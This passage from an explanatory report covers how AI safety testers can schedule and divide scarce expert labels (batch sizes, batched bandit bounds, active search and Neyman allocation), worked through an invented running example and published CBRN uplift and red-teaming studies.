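# Choosing what to test next in AI safety evaluation when expert labels arrive late and in batches

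## What is the problem, and why are expert labels slow?

AI safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, usually before its developer releases it. Testers send the model prompts, and a person or a program judges the responses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts tests for the most serious kinds of misuse into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it.

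A computer can grade some model outputs, such as answers to multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, and scripts, which either run or fail. Free text about a specialist subject is harder to grade. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen, nobody is allowed to check the steps by trying them. A lay reader can see that the text looks alarming, but only someone who has worked with such organisms can tell whether the steps would succeed.

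The tester asks a specialist, whose verdict comes back days or weeks later, usually along with many others. The tester can get only a limited number of verdicts, so they have to choose which prompts to send to the specialist, and make most of those choices before seeing the earlier verdicts. Statisticians have long studied closely related problems, mostly without AI in mind.

### The testing loop

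The tester starts with a *pool*, a fixed collection of candidate prompts. An *expert label* is a specialist's verdict on one model response, recorded as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The *failure rate* is the share of prompts in the pool on which the model fails. Testing then runs in a loop.

1. The model answers the prompts in the pool, and the tester stores the responses.
2. The tester picks a *batch* of prompts and sends the responses to experts. All the prompts in a batch go out before any label from that batch comes back.
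3. The tester waits. Labels that experts owe but have not yet delivered are *pending*.
4. The labels return, and the tester revises the picture of where the failures lie.
5. The tester picks a new batch, and so on until the time or the budget runs out.

A *round* is one pass through steps 2 to 4. Before the first round, the tester usually divides the pool into *strata*, which are groups of prompts that share, for example, a harm category or a similar score from a *judge*. A judge is an automatic grader, usually a language model, that is fast and cheap but may be biased. The *allocation* is the rule for dividing the labels among strata or prompts.

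People who call expert labelling slow tend to conflate batch size, turnaround and the number of rounds. Batch size is the number of prompts sent out together. Turnaround is the time between sending a response to an expert and receiving the label. If the tester waits for each batch before sending the next, the number of rounds is the testing window divided by the turnaround, rounded down. A tester with a budget of 300 labels can request them in one batch of 300, three batches of 100, or 300 batches of one. With one batch, the tester can never use results to change what to test next. With three batches, the tester can do so twice, and with 300 batches, 299 times. The number of chances is always one less than the number of rounds, because no labels are left to request after the last batch returns.

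Batch size, turnaround time and the number of rounds affect one another. Suppose an expert needs an hour per response, and ten experts can each spare five hours a week. A batch of 100 then takes two weeks and a batch of 200 takes four, so doubling the batch halves the number of rounds that fit in a fixed period. More experts would shorten the turnaround, but some delays, such as briefing the graders or settling disputes between them, would not shrink.

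### A running example

The same invented case will serve throughout. It is arithmetic on made-up numbers, and no expert has labelled any of it.

| Stratum | Prompts | True failure rate | Failures in the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1% | 60 |
| B | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| C | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 7.6% | 760 |

The tester knows how many prompts each stratum holds but needs the labels to estimate the failure rates. Each prompt has one stored response, so each has one fixed true outcome. The tester has a budget of 300 labels and a window of six weeks. Each batch of labels takes two weeks to come back, so there is time for three rounds, with 100 labels in each if the tester splits the budget evenly.

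On the first day, the tester sends off 100 prompts, chosen without any labels. The labels come back at the end of week two, when the tester sends the second batch. The third batch goes out at the end of week four, and its labels arrive as the six-week window closes, leaving no time to analyze them. The tester can therefore use labels to choose only two of the three batches.

### Finding failures, measuring them, comparing systems

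Which prompts belong in a batch depends on the tester's goal. *Discovery* means finding many failures, usually so that the developer can fix them. *Estimation* means measuring the failure rate. *Comparison* means deciding which of several systems is safest.

In the example, the best stratum for discovery is C. A tester who knew this from the start and used all 300 labels there would expect to find 120 failures, compared with about 23 if the 300 labels went to a random sample of the whole pool.

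That same set of 300 prompts would give a very poor estimate of the pool's failure rate. Its own failure rate is about 40%, more than five times the true figure for the pool, and it provides no information about the other 9,000 prompts. To estimate the pool's rate, the tester has to get labels for prompts in stratum A, even though 99 in 100 of them will pass. A is six tenths of the pool, so if its failure rate were 5% instead of 1%, the overall rate would be 10% instead of 7.6%. The tester can detect that difference only by labeling prompts from A.

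The most useful prompts to label change again when the goal is to compare systems. Suppose a second system matches the first in strata A and C but fails on only 5% of prompts in B, for an overall failure rate of 6.1%. The systems differ only in B, so labels in A and C mostly confirm that they behave alike there. A prompt on which both systems fail is useful for discovery but almost useless for comparison. Comparison also takes more labels, because each system's response to a prompt needs its own label. With two systems, 300 labels cover only 150 prompts.

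Most testing programmes have all three goals and can partly meet each of them, but a batch chosen for one goal will usually serve the other two worse than a batch chosen for them. It therefore helps to decide beforehand which goal gets priority.

### The statistics the loop needs

A *probability sample* is a set of prompts chosen by a chance procedure that gives every prompt in the pool a known, non-zero probability of selection. If the tester draws 300 of the 10,000 prompts uniformly at random, each prompt's *selection probability* is 3%. The probabilities can differ between prompts, but the tester needs to know them to draw conclusions about the unlabelled prompts from the labelled ones. Prompts picked because they looked interesting have no known selection probabilities, even if the choices were sensible.

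Even a fair draw gives a slightly different estimate each time. The *variance* measures this scatter as the average squared distance between the estimate and its mean over all the samples the tester might have drawn. Its square root, the *standard error*, is easier to read because it is in the same units as the estimate. For a simple random sample of n prompts from a pool with failure rate p, the standard error is close to √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, with p = 0.076 and n = 300, it is about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples would give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, or between about 4.6% and 10.6%. After the first 100 labels, the standard error is 2.7 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many labels.

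With 150 labels for each of the two imaginary systems, on separate random samples, the standard error of the difference between their rates is about 2.9 points. The true difference is 1.5 points, so the tester would do little better than guess. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists large enough samples and measuring statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. Large samples and high power are hard to get when experts must supply the labels.

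A *prior* is what the tester believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the labels, expressed in probabilities, and a *posterior* is the updated belief after seeing them. Suppose the tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in each stratum. The first batch is a random draw of 100, which puts about 60 prompts in A, 30 in B and 10 in C. If 4 of the 10 labels from C are failures, the posterior for C has a mean of 42% and a standard deviation of 14 points, so C appears to have a high failure rate, but the exact rate is still uncertain. In A there is a 55% chance that all 60 labels come back as passes. The posterior mean for A would then be 1.6% rather than zero, which is reasonable because a stratum that contains 60 failures could easily produce 60 passes in a row.

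Last, a *bandit* is a problem of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler has a limited number of coins and faces several machines with different, unknown rates of payout. Each coin may win something, and the gambler also learns about the machine from the result, so the gambler has to weigh playing the machine that looks best against trying one that might be better. For a tester whose goal is discovery, the strata are the machines, a label is a coin and a failure is a win. The textbook gambler sees the result of each coin before choosing where to put the next, but the tester in the running example requests 100 labels at once and waits two weeks for them.

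### Who the experts are

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of a large expert-grading exercise. The paper, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift trial of a model that Amazon had not yet released. Non-experts wrote attack plans with or without the model's help, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

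The study needed two kinds of specialist. The 46 technical experts (12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological and 11 nuclear) had a PhD in the field or were well on the way to one, or else had weapons expertise or, for radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at reactors. The 32 operational experts knew how terrorists and criminal groups work, either from research or from time in the military, intelligence or law enforcement, typically ten years or more. The two groups add up to 78, but Gupta and colleagues give a total of 67, probably because the same people graded the radiological and nuclear plans. Those two panels largely overlapped, according to the paper, and counting 11 people once instead of twice gives 67. If so, a well-funded study had about eleven technical specialists to cover two of its four domains. Novices were easier to find, and more than 2,000 people registered.

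The workload explains much of the slowness. Two technical and two operational experts graded every plan. If a pair differed by more than 3 points on an 11-point scale, or 30 points on a percentage, another expert adjudicated, which could not begin until the earlier ratings were in. The group sizes imply roughly 700 plans, and so at least 2,800 gradings, or more than 40 per expert. For each technical grading, an expert scored the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of every stage of the plan, then two likelihoods for the plan as a whole. Ordinary red-teaming should take less work per label, because most model responses are shorter than an attack plan and a yes-or-no label is quicker to give than a page of scores, but it also depends on a few dozen people.

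Other panels are smaller. Gupta and colleagues, comparing earlier work, list a 2025 Amazon evaluation in which three experts scored 120 prompts, about the size of one batch in the running example. The OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) based its human baseline for a laboratory troubleshooting test on 12 PhD biologists, each with at least a year of hands-on laboratory work. They answered the questions rather than grading the model, but graders would have to come from much the same population.

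Developers save expert time by having experts help write questions and scoring guides, and leaving the grading to a model. For the long-form biology questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company designed the scoring guide with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, used one of its own models as the grader, and checked the grader's agreement with one "trusted biosecurity expert". More than a year later, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, describes a similar approach, in which a panel of three language models grades free-form answers in advanced biology against guides that experts wrote.

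Reflection AI also bought human red-teaming from two companies, 1,000 hours from Handshake and 500 from Mercor, across 13 categories of harm ranging from biological weapons to copyright. An even split would give each category about 115 hours. Failures from earlier rounds were used to train the model, so this was a real testing loop, but the model changed between rounds. The hours were spent attacking the model and can't be converted into a number of expert labels.

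### What a label costs, and how long testers have

Hard figures on pay are rare, but Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid biologists $200 for each task they finished in *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for AI agents from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The work took 175 person-hours in all. Each task had a five-hour limit, so someone who took the full time earned $40 an hour. These biologists, too, were doing the tasks to provide a human baseline, not grading. At $40 an hour and one hour per response, the 300 labels in the running example would cost $12,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. The true price is probably higher, since people with weapons expertise are scarcer than biologists who can write code. Gupta and colleagues describe their reliance on human graders as a significant constraint on both cost and scale. But if these figures are even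 roughly right, the shortage is more of people and calendar time than of money.

Turnaround time is the number that matters most here, but very little has been published on it. Gupta and colleagues give a detailed account but no turnaround time. Reporting standards may be part of the reason. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests. It covers who the human graders were, how they worked and how far they agreed. It also includes an item on the time set aside for interpreting the results before release, but no separate item on how long the grading took. The two weeks in the running example are therefore an assumption, though a plausible one given the workloads above.

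The length of the testing window is better documented, at least for outside evaluators. Under the EU Code, they should get at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found much shorter periods in practice, with about one week for the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find the obvious weaknesses but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. With a longer window, however, the developer may keep changing the model during testing.

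The six weeks in the running example are generous compared with these figures. A window of twenty business days, or four weeks, fits two rounds of labeling at a two-week turnaround, which allows one informed change of plan. Three rounds would fit only if labels came back within six business days. A one-week window would close before any labels came back. Evaluators who store the model's responses while they have access can still send them to experts afterwards and complete the measurement, but the labels can't inform the release decision if the developer has already made it when they arrive.

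## How much is lost when labels come back in batches instead of one at a time?

A tester who sends experts 100 prompts in one batch has to choose all of them before seeing any of their labels. If the labels came back one at a time, a run of passes in one stratum would be a reason to try another. In a batch, the experts label every prompt planned for that stratum, even if the first ones all pass.

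Statisticians and computer scientists have studied how much is lost when results arrive in batches instead of one at a time, mostly for clinical trials, advertising and drug discovery. Their evidence consists of theorems, simulations and replays of recorded experiments. None of the work below involved experts grading an AI model.

### Regret

The usual measure of the loss is *regret*, the payoff from always choosing the best option minus the expected payoff of the choices actually made. For a tester whose goal is discovery, the payoff is the number of failures found and the best option is the stratum with the highest failure rate. With T labels,

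regret = T × μ\* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T),

where μ\* is the highest failure rate of any stratum and μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the failure rates of the strata that supplied each prompt. A label spent in a weaker stratum adds that stratum's *gap*, its distance below μ\*, to the regret.

In the running example, stratum C is the best option, with a gap of 30 percentage points over B and 39 over A. Putting all 300 labels in C would find 120 failures on average, while splitting them evenly over the three strata would find 51, a regret of 69. With a single batch and no advance information about the strata, the tester has no reason to prefer any other split.

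Regret suits discovery only, because it counts nearly all the labels in A, which estimation needs, as waste.

### How the loss falls as batches are added

*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) analyses the case of two options, such as two treatments in a clinical trial. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to any number of options. Both papers give a bound on regret that depends on the gaps between the options' average rewards, and another that covers the worst case.

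The gap-dependent bound is easiest to read in the version of Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*. With B batches, regret is at most of order

T^(1/B) × log T × (the sum of 1/gap over the weaker options).

The 1/gap appears because it takes about 1/gap² labels to notice a gap, and each of those labels adds one gap to the loss. Without batching, the best possible bound is log T times the same sum, so the extra factor of T^(1/B) comes from batching. The tester may reach the number of labels needed to notice the gap partway through a large batch, but can't see them until the batch comes back. If each batch multiplies the total number of labels by T^(1/B), the tester may use up to T^(1/B) times as many labels as needed before noticing the gap.

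The worst-case bound holds for every possible gap. A large gap is soon obvious and a tiny one loses little per label, so gaps in between cause the largest losses. The bound is of order T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−B))), with a further factor for the number of options, compared with the square root of T for a tester who sees each label immediately. For 300 labels, the two expressions give the following values.

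| Batches | Gap-dependent penalty, T^(1/B) | Worst-case term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 45 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 26 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 19 |
| 300 (one label each) | 1.0 | 17 |

The loss drops by far the most with the second batch, when the tester can first use earlier results. For T labels, about log T batches are enough to bring the gap-dependent bound within a constant factor of the sequential one. That is roughly six batches for 300 labels (ln 300 ≈ 5.7). For the worst-case bound, about log log T batches are enough, which is two or three for 300 labels. Gao and colleagues also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can achieve these bounds with many fewer batches.

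The same log log T appears in later work on harder problems. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) covers payoffs that vary smoothly over a continuous range of options. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) covers problems where the analyst doesn't know beforehand how often the options nearly tie.

These bounds leave out constants, which matter a great deal when the budget is a few hundred labels. Esfandiari and colleagues give a constant of 9. For the running example, with three strata and three batches, their formula bounds regret at about 3,050 missed failures, yet putting all 300 labels in A would miss only 117. Even with 300 batches of one label, the bound is above 700. The worst-case theorem of Perchet and colleagues holds only under a condition linking the number of batches to T, which for two batches requires more than 13 billion observations. The table therefore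 gives a fair idea of the shape of the curve, but 6.7 is not a reliable estimate of how many times worse three batches are than getting labels one at a time.

Simulations are more encouraging, though they too use large samples. Gao and colleagues simulated 50,000 draws from three options, one with an average payoff of 0.6 and the others with 0.5, and found that a method using four batches performed nearly as well as a standard method with no batching. Perchet and colleagues found that their method with five batches beat a well-known algorithm that used about 50, on normally distributed outcomes and samples between 10,000 and 40,000. For a trial that measures outcomes after six months, they calculated that their schedule would finish in a year and a half, whereas the other algorithm could need 56 batches, which would take 28 years.

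These results assume that failure rates don't change during testing. Esfandiari and colleagues showed that if payoffs can change arbitrarily during the experiment, the loss is at least of order T/B, which is 100 for the running example. Matching the sequential result would then take at least on the order of ten batches. The tester here avoids this problem by storing one response per prompt, as long as the stored responses still represent the model.

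### Why the first batch should be small

A simple procedure achieves these bounds. Gao and colleagues call it batched successive elimination:

1. Fix the batch sizes in advance.
2. Divide the first batch evenly among the strata.
3. When the labels return, drop any stratum whose observed failure rate is clearly below the leader's.
4. Divide the next batch evenly among the strata that remain, and repeat.
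5. Put the whole last batch into the stratum with the highest observed rate.

Step 5 includes no exploration because there is no later batch in which to use the results. "Clearly below" means a shortfall of at least √(γ log(TK)/τ), where K is the number of strata, τ is the number of labels each surviving stratum has received, and γ sets how cautious the rule is.

For the worst-case bound, Gao and colleagues choose the batch sizes so that each running total of labels is a fixed number, a, times the square root of the previous total. With 300 labels and three rounds, a is about 26 and the running totals are 26, 133 and 300. The batches therefore hold about 26, 107 and 167 prompts.

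The square root appears because, after t labels, the tester can detect gaps only down to roughly 1/√t. Any undetected gap is no larger than that, so the loss from it by the end of the next batch is at most the new running total times 1/√t. With the growing schedule, this limit is about 26 in every round: 26 × 1 in the first, when the gap could be anything up to 1, then 133/√26, then 300/√133. Three equal batches of 100 give 100, 20 and 21. The first figure is so high because the tester commits 100 labels while the gap could still be as large as 1. Making the first batch smaller spreads the risk evenly over the rounds. Perchet and colleagues likewise found that equal batches give poor bounds when there are few of them.

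The schedule for the gap-dependent bound instead multiplies the running total of labels by T^(1/B) with each batch, which gives batches of about 7, 38 and 255. The sizes also depend on how logarithmic factors are handled. Perchet and colleagues include them in their worst-case schedule for two options, which splits 300 labels into roughly 33, 70 and 196. All of these schedules start with a small batch and grow, which matters more than the exact sizes.

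In the running example, the elimination step has no effect. The proofs need γ to be at least 12, and with so few labels, a stratum would then have to fall short by more than 100 percentage points to be dropped before the last batch goes out. That is impossible, so the procedure samples the strata evenly until then and takes the whole last batch from one stratum. The expected number of failures found can be calculated from the made-up rates.

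| Batch sizes | Labels spread evenly | Labels on the leading stratum | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 0 | 51 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 200 | 100 | 74 |
| 26, 107, 167 | 133 | 167 | 89 |
| 7, 38, 255 | 45 | 255 | 108 |

The last row includes a chance of about 2% that B overtakes C after 45 labels and the tester picks the wrong stratum. That row's schedule does best here because the gaps between strata are large. With gaps of a few points, choosing after 15 labels per stratum would be little better than guessing, and the more cautious schedule would be safer.

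A tester could instead ignore the formula and put all remaining tests on the leading stratum as soon as the first batch of labels is back. That would find about 97 failures with a first batch of 100 and about 109 with a first batch of 26, although with the smaller batch the leader would be the wrong stratum about one time in fifteen. In *Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Karpov and Zhang (2021) propose a compromise that divides each batch in proportion to the current probability that each option is the best. They proved the same T^(1/B) trade-off only for two options, but the method did significantly better than earlier batched algorithms in their experiments on synthetic and real data.

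Whether a schedule of growing batches fits the calendar depends on what slows the experts down. If the only limit is their time, and the ten part-time experts from the earlier example together label 50 responses a week, a batch of 26 takes about half a week, 107 takes just over two weeks and 167 takes a little over three. The total is six weeks, the same as with equal batches. But if briefing and disputes make every batch take at least two weeks, three rounds fit into six weeks only if the last 167 labels also come back in two weeks, which would take about 17 experts instead of ten.

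The tester can schedule the batches in advance, which makes it easier to book experts. Gao and colleagues proved that choosing each batch size based on earlier results gives essentially no better worst-case performance than the best fixed schedule, and *Batched Kernelized Bandits* reports the same finding for smooth payoffs.

### When the failures are hidden

The results so far concern a few options, each of which the tester can sample many times. Batching can do much more harm in a search for rare failures among thousands of individual prompts. In *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search* (2018), Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues studied how to find as many members of a rare class as possible with a fixed budget of T labels. They proved that for some pools, the best one-at-a-time policy finds on the order of b/log T times as many targets as the best policy with batches of size b. For batches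 of 100 and a budget of 300 labels, that ratio is about 17, again without the constant.

The proof uses a specially constructed pool that contains a large set of targets and a binary tree with directions to them. Each label on the correct path shows whether to go left or right next, while labels elsewhere in the tree are useless. A tester who gets labels one at a time can follow the correct path from the start, but one who gets them in batches has to request labels on many branches at once, before learning which branch matters.

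In a simplified version, suppose the path to the trove has 20 turns. With 300 labels one at a time, the tester uses 20 to find the way and 280 on the trove. With three batches of 100, the first batch covers the top six levels of the tree, which have 63 nodes, and part of the seventh. The second batch covers about as many levels again. The tester then has to use the last batch to guess among the 256 or so places that remain, or somewhat fewer with luck, and on average finds about one failure from the trove.

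*Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) gives a related example, locating a threshold on a line. With 1,024 possible positions, a binary search needs ten labels, while a single batch that is sure to succeed needs 1,023. Three batches of ten are also enough, because ten evenly spaced labels narrow the range elevenfold. A few rounds help more here than in the tree because every label on the line gives information about where the threshold is, whereas in the tree only the labels on the path help.

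Batching does the kind of damage seen in the tree only when the failures sit together in a place that the tester can reach only by following a chain of clues, each of which makes sense only after the one before. If there are no clues, immediate labels don't help the tester either. If there are many overlapping clues, as when paraphrases of the same request tend to fail together, a batch will pick up several at once. A fixed pool of stored responses looks more like the case with overlapping clues, while a live attack, in which a red-teamer reads each answer before writing the next prompt, is closer to the tree. These comparisons are judgements about plausibility, since no one has measured where prompt pools fall between these cases.

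The best available evidence comes from drug discovery. Jiang and colleagues simulated searches for compounds that bind to a given protein, using ten datasets that averaged 553 active compounds among 100,000 presumed inactive ones. Each search could use 500 labels. The table compares a greedy rule, which always picks the compounds most likely to be active, with their own rule, which also considers how many labels remain.

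| Batch size | Rounds | Found by the greedy rule | Found by the forward-looking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 269.8 | 295.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 268.1 | 300.8 |
| 25 | 20 | 257.0 | 288.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 240.1 | 281.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 208.2 | 263.5 |

The greedy rule found 23% fewer compounds with batches of 100 than with single labels, and the forward-looking rule found 11% fewer. In five rounds, the forward-looking rule found nearly as many compounds as the greedy rule did in 500. Jiang and colleagues remark that the loss, averaged over all the rules they tried, grew linearly with batch size, as their theorem predicts. It grew slowly, though. By their figures, the average rule found roughly 1.5 times as many compounds with single labels as with batches of 100, far below 17 times.

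Chemically similar compounds tend to behave alike, which helps the search model on the drug data. In a companion paper, *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018), Jiang and colleagues warn that looking ahead could hurt if the model is wrong. A tester whose measure of similarity between prompts has little to do with which ones fail should expect worse results than these. The section on discovery covers how to fill such a batch.

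*Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gives a guarantee for benign pools, where returns diminish and the expected benefit of a label never rises as other labels come in. The tree doesn't meet this condition, because the directions make the trove far more valuable to search. Where the condition holds, a policy that uses on the order of log n × log k rounds gets close to 63% of what the best sequential policy achieves, where n is the number of candidates and k is the number of labels. For 10,000 prompts and 300 labels, log n × log k is about 53, which is far fewer than 300 rounds but far more than any tester in this position will get.

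### Planning for a handful of rounds

Most bandit theory describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit. *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale* (Che and Namkoong, 2023) instead computes a good plan for a small, fixed number of rounds, perhaps ten or fewer. The goal is to pick the best of several options at the end of the experiment, so the work applies most directly to comparison. Plans are judged by *simple regret*, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one, so failures found along the way don't count.

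The first step is to replace individual outcomes with averages. The average of many independent results follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, fairly closely, whatever the individual results look like. The planner can therefore treat each round as a single noisy measurement of each option, which is more precise when the option gets more labels. With a Gaussian prior, the planner can easily update its estimates and can calculate, before sending anything to be labeled, how much a given number of labels is likely to change them.

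After the ten labels described earlier, stratum C had an estimated failure rate of 42%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Under the Gaussian approximation, ten more labels would typically move the estimate by about 9 points, and 100 more would move it by about 13. The first few labels provide most of the value, so it is usually better to spread the rest among other options that might still turn out to be best.

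Che and Namkoong's preferred method, *residual horizon optimisation*, repeats a short cycle in every round:

1. Pretend that no more results will arrive until the end, so that one fixed division of labels has to serve for the whole remaining budget.
2. Find the division that gives the highest expected value for the option that will look best at the end.
3. Use that division for the next batch only.
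4. When the labels return, update the estimates and start again at step 1.

The simplifying assumption in step 1 makes the problem small enough to solve, and repeating the cycle still lets the plan respond to results. The method spreads its labels widely when many rounds remain. With one round left, the assumption is true, so the division of labels is optimal within the Gaussian model. In Che and Namkoong's illustration, that final division puts all the labels on the two leading options. Che and Namkoong also proved that, in this model, the method never does worse on average than giving every option an equal share.

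Residual horizon optimisation beat all nine other policies in 493 of 640 simulated cases (77%). In the baseline case, with ten options and batches of 100, its simple regret was 59% of equal allocation's. The figure was 70% for a standard form of Thompson sampling, which favours options in proportion to their chance of being best. With yes-or-no outcomes, both methods had a smaller advantage over equal allocation, with relative regret of 73% for residual horizon optimisation and 81% for Thompson sampling.

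Those yes-or-no cases had success rates close to 50%, where the Gaussian approximation works well. Failures of AI models are often much rarer. In stratum A, with its 1% failure rate, a third of a batch of 100 would contain no failures about 72% of the time, and a bell curve fits such data poorly. The simulations don't show how well the method would work at such low rates. It would help to try it first on simulated data with the failure rates the tester expects.

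### When another round is worth having

Che and Namkoong also conclude that adapting helps only when the gaps between options are about the same size as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels in a round. If the gaps are much larger, one round is enough to find the best option. If they are much smaller, noise hides them even after many rounds, and no adaptive method can improve on equal allocation.

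For a round of 100 labels, 1/√n is 10 percentage points. This is only a rough scale for the noise, which also depends on the failure rates and on how many options share the batch. A better check is to compare the expected gap with the standard error of the difference after one round.

The running example contains all three situations. If the first 100 labels are split evenly, each stratum gets about 33. The difference between C and B is 30 points, with a standard error of about 10. The chance that B equals or exceeds C is around 0.2%, so one round is enough to identify the worst stratum. The difference between B and A is 9 points, with a standard error of 5 to 6, so a second round would help confirm it.

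The two systems in the earlier comparison have failure rates of 7.6% and 6.1%. After one round with 50 random prompts for each system, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, more than three times the true difference. A tester who shifted labels from one system to the other in later rounds would mostly be responding to noise. The tester needs more labels, or prompts on which the systems are more likely to differ, and extra rounds of the same kind won't substitute for either.

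If the testing window is short and the expected gaps are very large or very small, the tester loses little by sending everything in one or two rounds. But the gaps are usually unknown at the start, which is another reason to keep the first batch small.

### Buying fewer rounds with more labels

A tester who can't get more rounds may be able to get more labels. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, worked out how many extra labels make up for having fewer rounds in a different task, training one predictor to be accurate on each of k data sources. For example, the predictor could be a classifier that imitates the experts' verdicts across k categories of harm.

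Let d measure how flexible the predictor is, and so how many labels it needs for a single category, and let k be the number of categories. If we ignore logarithmic factors and the accuracy required, a single round takes about d × k labels in total, and r rounds take about d × k^(c/r), where c is a constant between 1 and 2. Three rounds take about d × √k, which for 100 categories is a tenth of what a single round takes. With about log k rounds, the total is about d + k, which is close to the best possible.

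Part of the proof shows where the saving comes from. Suppose one category out of 100 is very hard and needs 1,000 labels, ten are moderately hard and need 100 each, and the other 89 need ten each. The tester doesn't know how hard each category is.

- With three rounds, the tester takes ten labels from every category and sets aside the 89 easy ones, then takes 100 from each of the remaining 11, then 1,000 from the last. The total is about 3,100.
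- With two rounds, the tester has to skip a step, either by taking 100 labels from every category at the start or by taking 1,000 from each of the 11 suspects. Both cost about 11,000 or more.

The logic is the same as for the growing batches: a quick check of everything, then a more thorough check of what remains. But this trade-off between rounds and labels holds only if some predictor in the chosen family can match the labels perfectly. When none can, which is likely if experts sometimes disagree, Haghtalab and colleagues' method needs on the order of √k rounds for k categories to use close to the fewest possible labels. For 100 categories, that is about ten rounds, or 20 weeks at two weeks per round.

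## How should a label budget be divided to measure the failure rate?

Bandit methods move labels towards the stratum with the most failures, which suits discovery but gives a poor estimate of the pool's failure rate. Survey statisticians worked out in the 1930s how to divide a sample for estimation. Their formula depends on how variable the outcomes are in each stratum, which the tester has to guess or learn from early labels. A tester who relies too heavily on a few early labels can get a worse estimate than one who never adapts.

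### Neyman allocation

To estimate the pool's failure rate from strata, the tester draws prompts at random within each stratum, multiplies each stratum's observed failure rate by its share of the pool, and adds up the results. Let W be a stratum's share of the pool, n its number of labels and σ the standard deviation of its outcomes. For yes-or-no labels with failure rate p, σ = √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 when half the prompts fail and drops to zero when all of them pass or all of them fail. Ignoring the small gain from never drawing the same prompt twice,

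variance of the estimate = the sum of W²σ²/n over the strata.

One more label in a stratum lowers that stratum's term in the variance by about W²σ²/n². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the tester could improve the estimate by moving a label to the stratum where it is larger. The reduction is therefore the same in every stratum at the best division, which happens when n is proportional to W × σ. This is called *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

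| Stratum | Share of pool (W) | Standard deviation (σ) | W × σ | Labels out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 90 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 136 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.049 | 74 |

Stratum C has the most variable outcomes but gets the fewest labels because it is small. Stratum A is twice as big as B but gets fewer labels because nearly all its prompts pass. The next table compares this division with simpler ones. The last column shows how many labels each would need to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 300 labels.

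| Division | A | B | C | Standard error (points) | Labels to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 180 | about 90 | about 30 | 1.53 | 534 |
| Proportional to size | 180 | 90 | 30 | 1.38 | 433 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.19 | 321 |
| Neyman | 90 | 136 | 74 | 1.15 | 300 |

Proportional division gives a less variable estimate than a simple random sample, even though the expected number of prompts from each group is the same. In a simple random sample, the number of prompts from C varies by chance, and the estimate rises or falls with it.

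Equal division does nearly as well as Neyman allocation here because the standard error changes slowly near its minimum. If two strata are the same size and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, equal division gives a variance only 11% higher than Neyman allocation does. But equal division ignores stratum size, so it does worse when one stratum is much larger than the rest.

If labels cost more in some strata than in others, the rule in *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) is to divide each stratum's W × σ by the square root of the cost of a label there. If a label in C cost four times as much as one elsewhere, C's weight would halve. Delay can also change the best division. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (2025) shows that when patients' results arrive late, the best allocation in a clinical trial varies from stage to stage. For one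 group of simulated patients, the variance was 1.62 with an allocation that accounted for the delay and 2.95 with Neyman's.

### The small-pilot trap

The obvious way to apply the formula is to label a small first batch, or *pilot*, and use it to estimate each σ. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule. It works well with a large pilot, but with a small one it can divide the budget badly when failures are rare.

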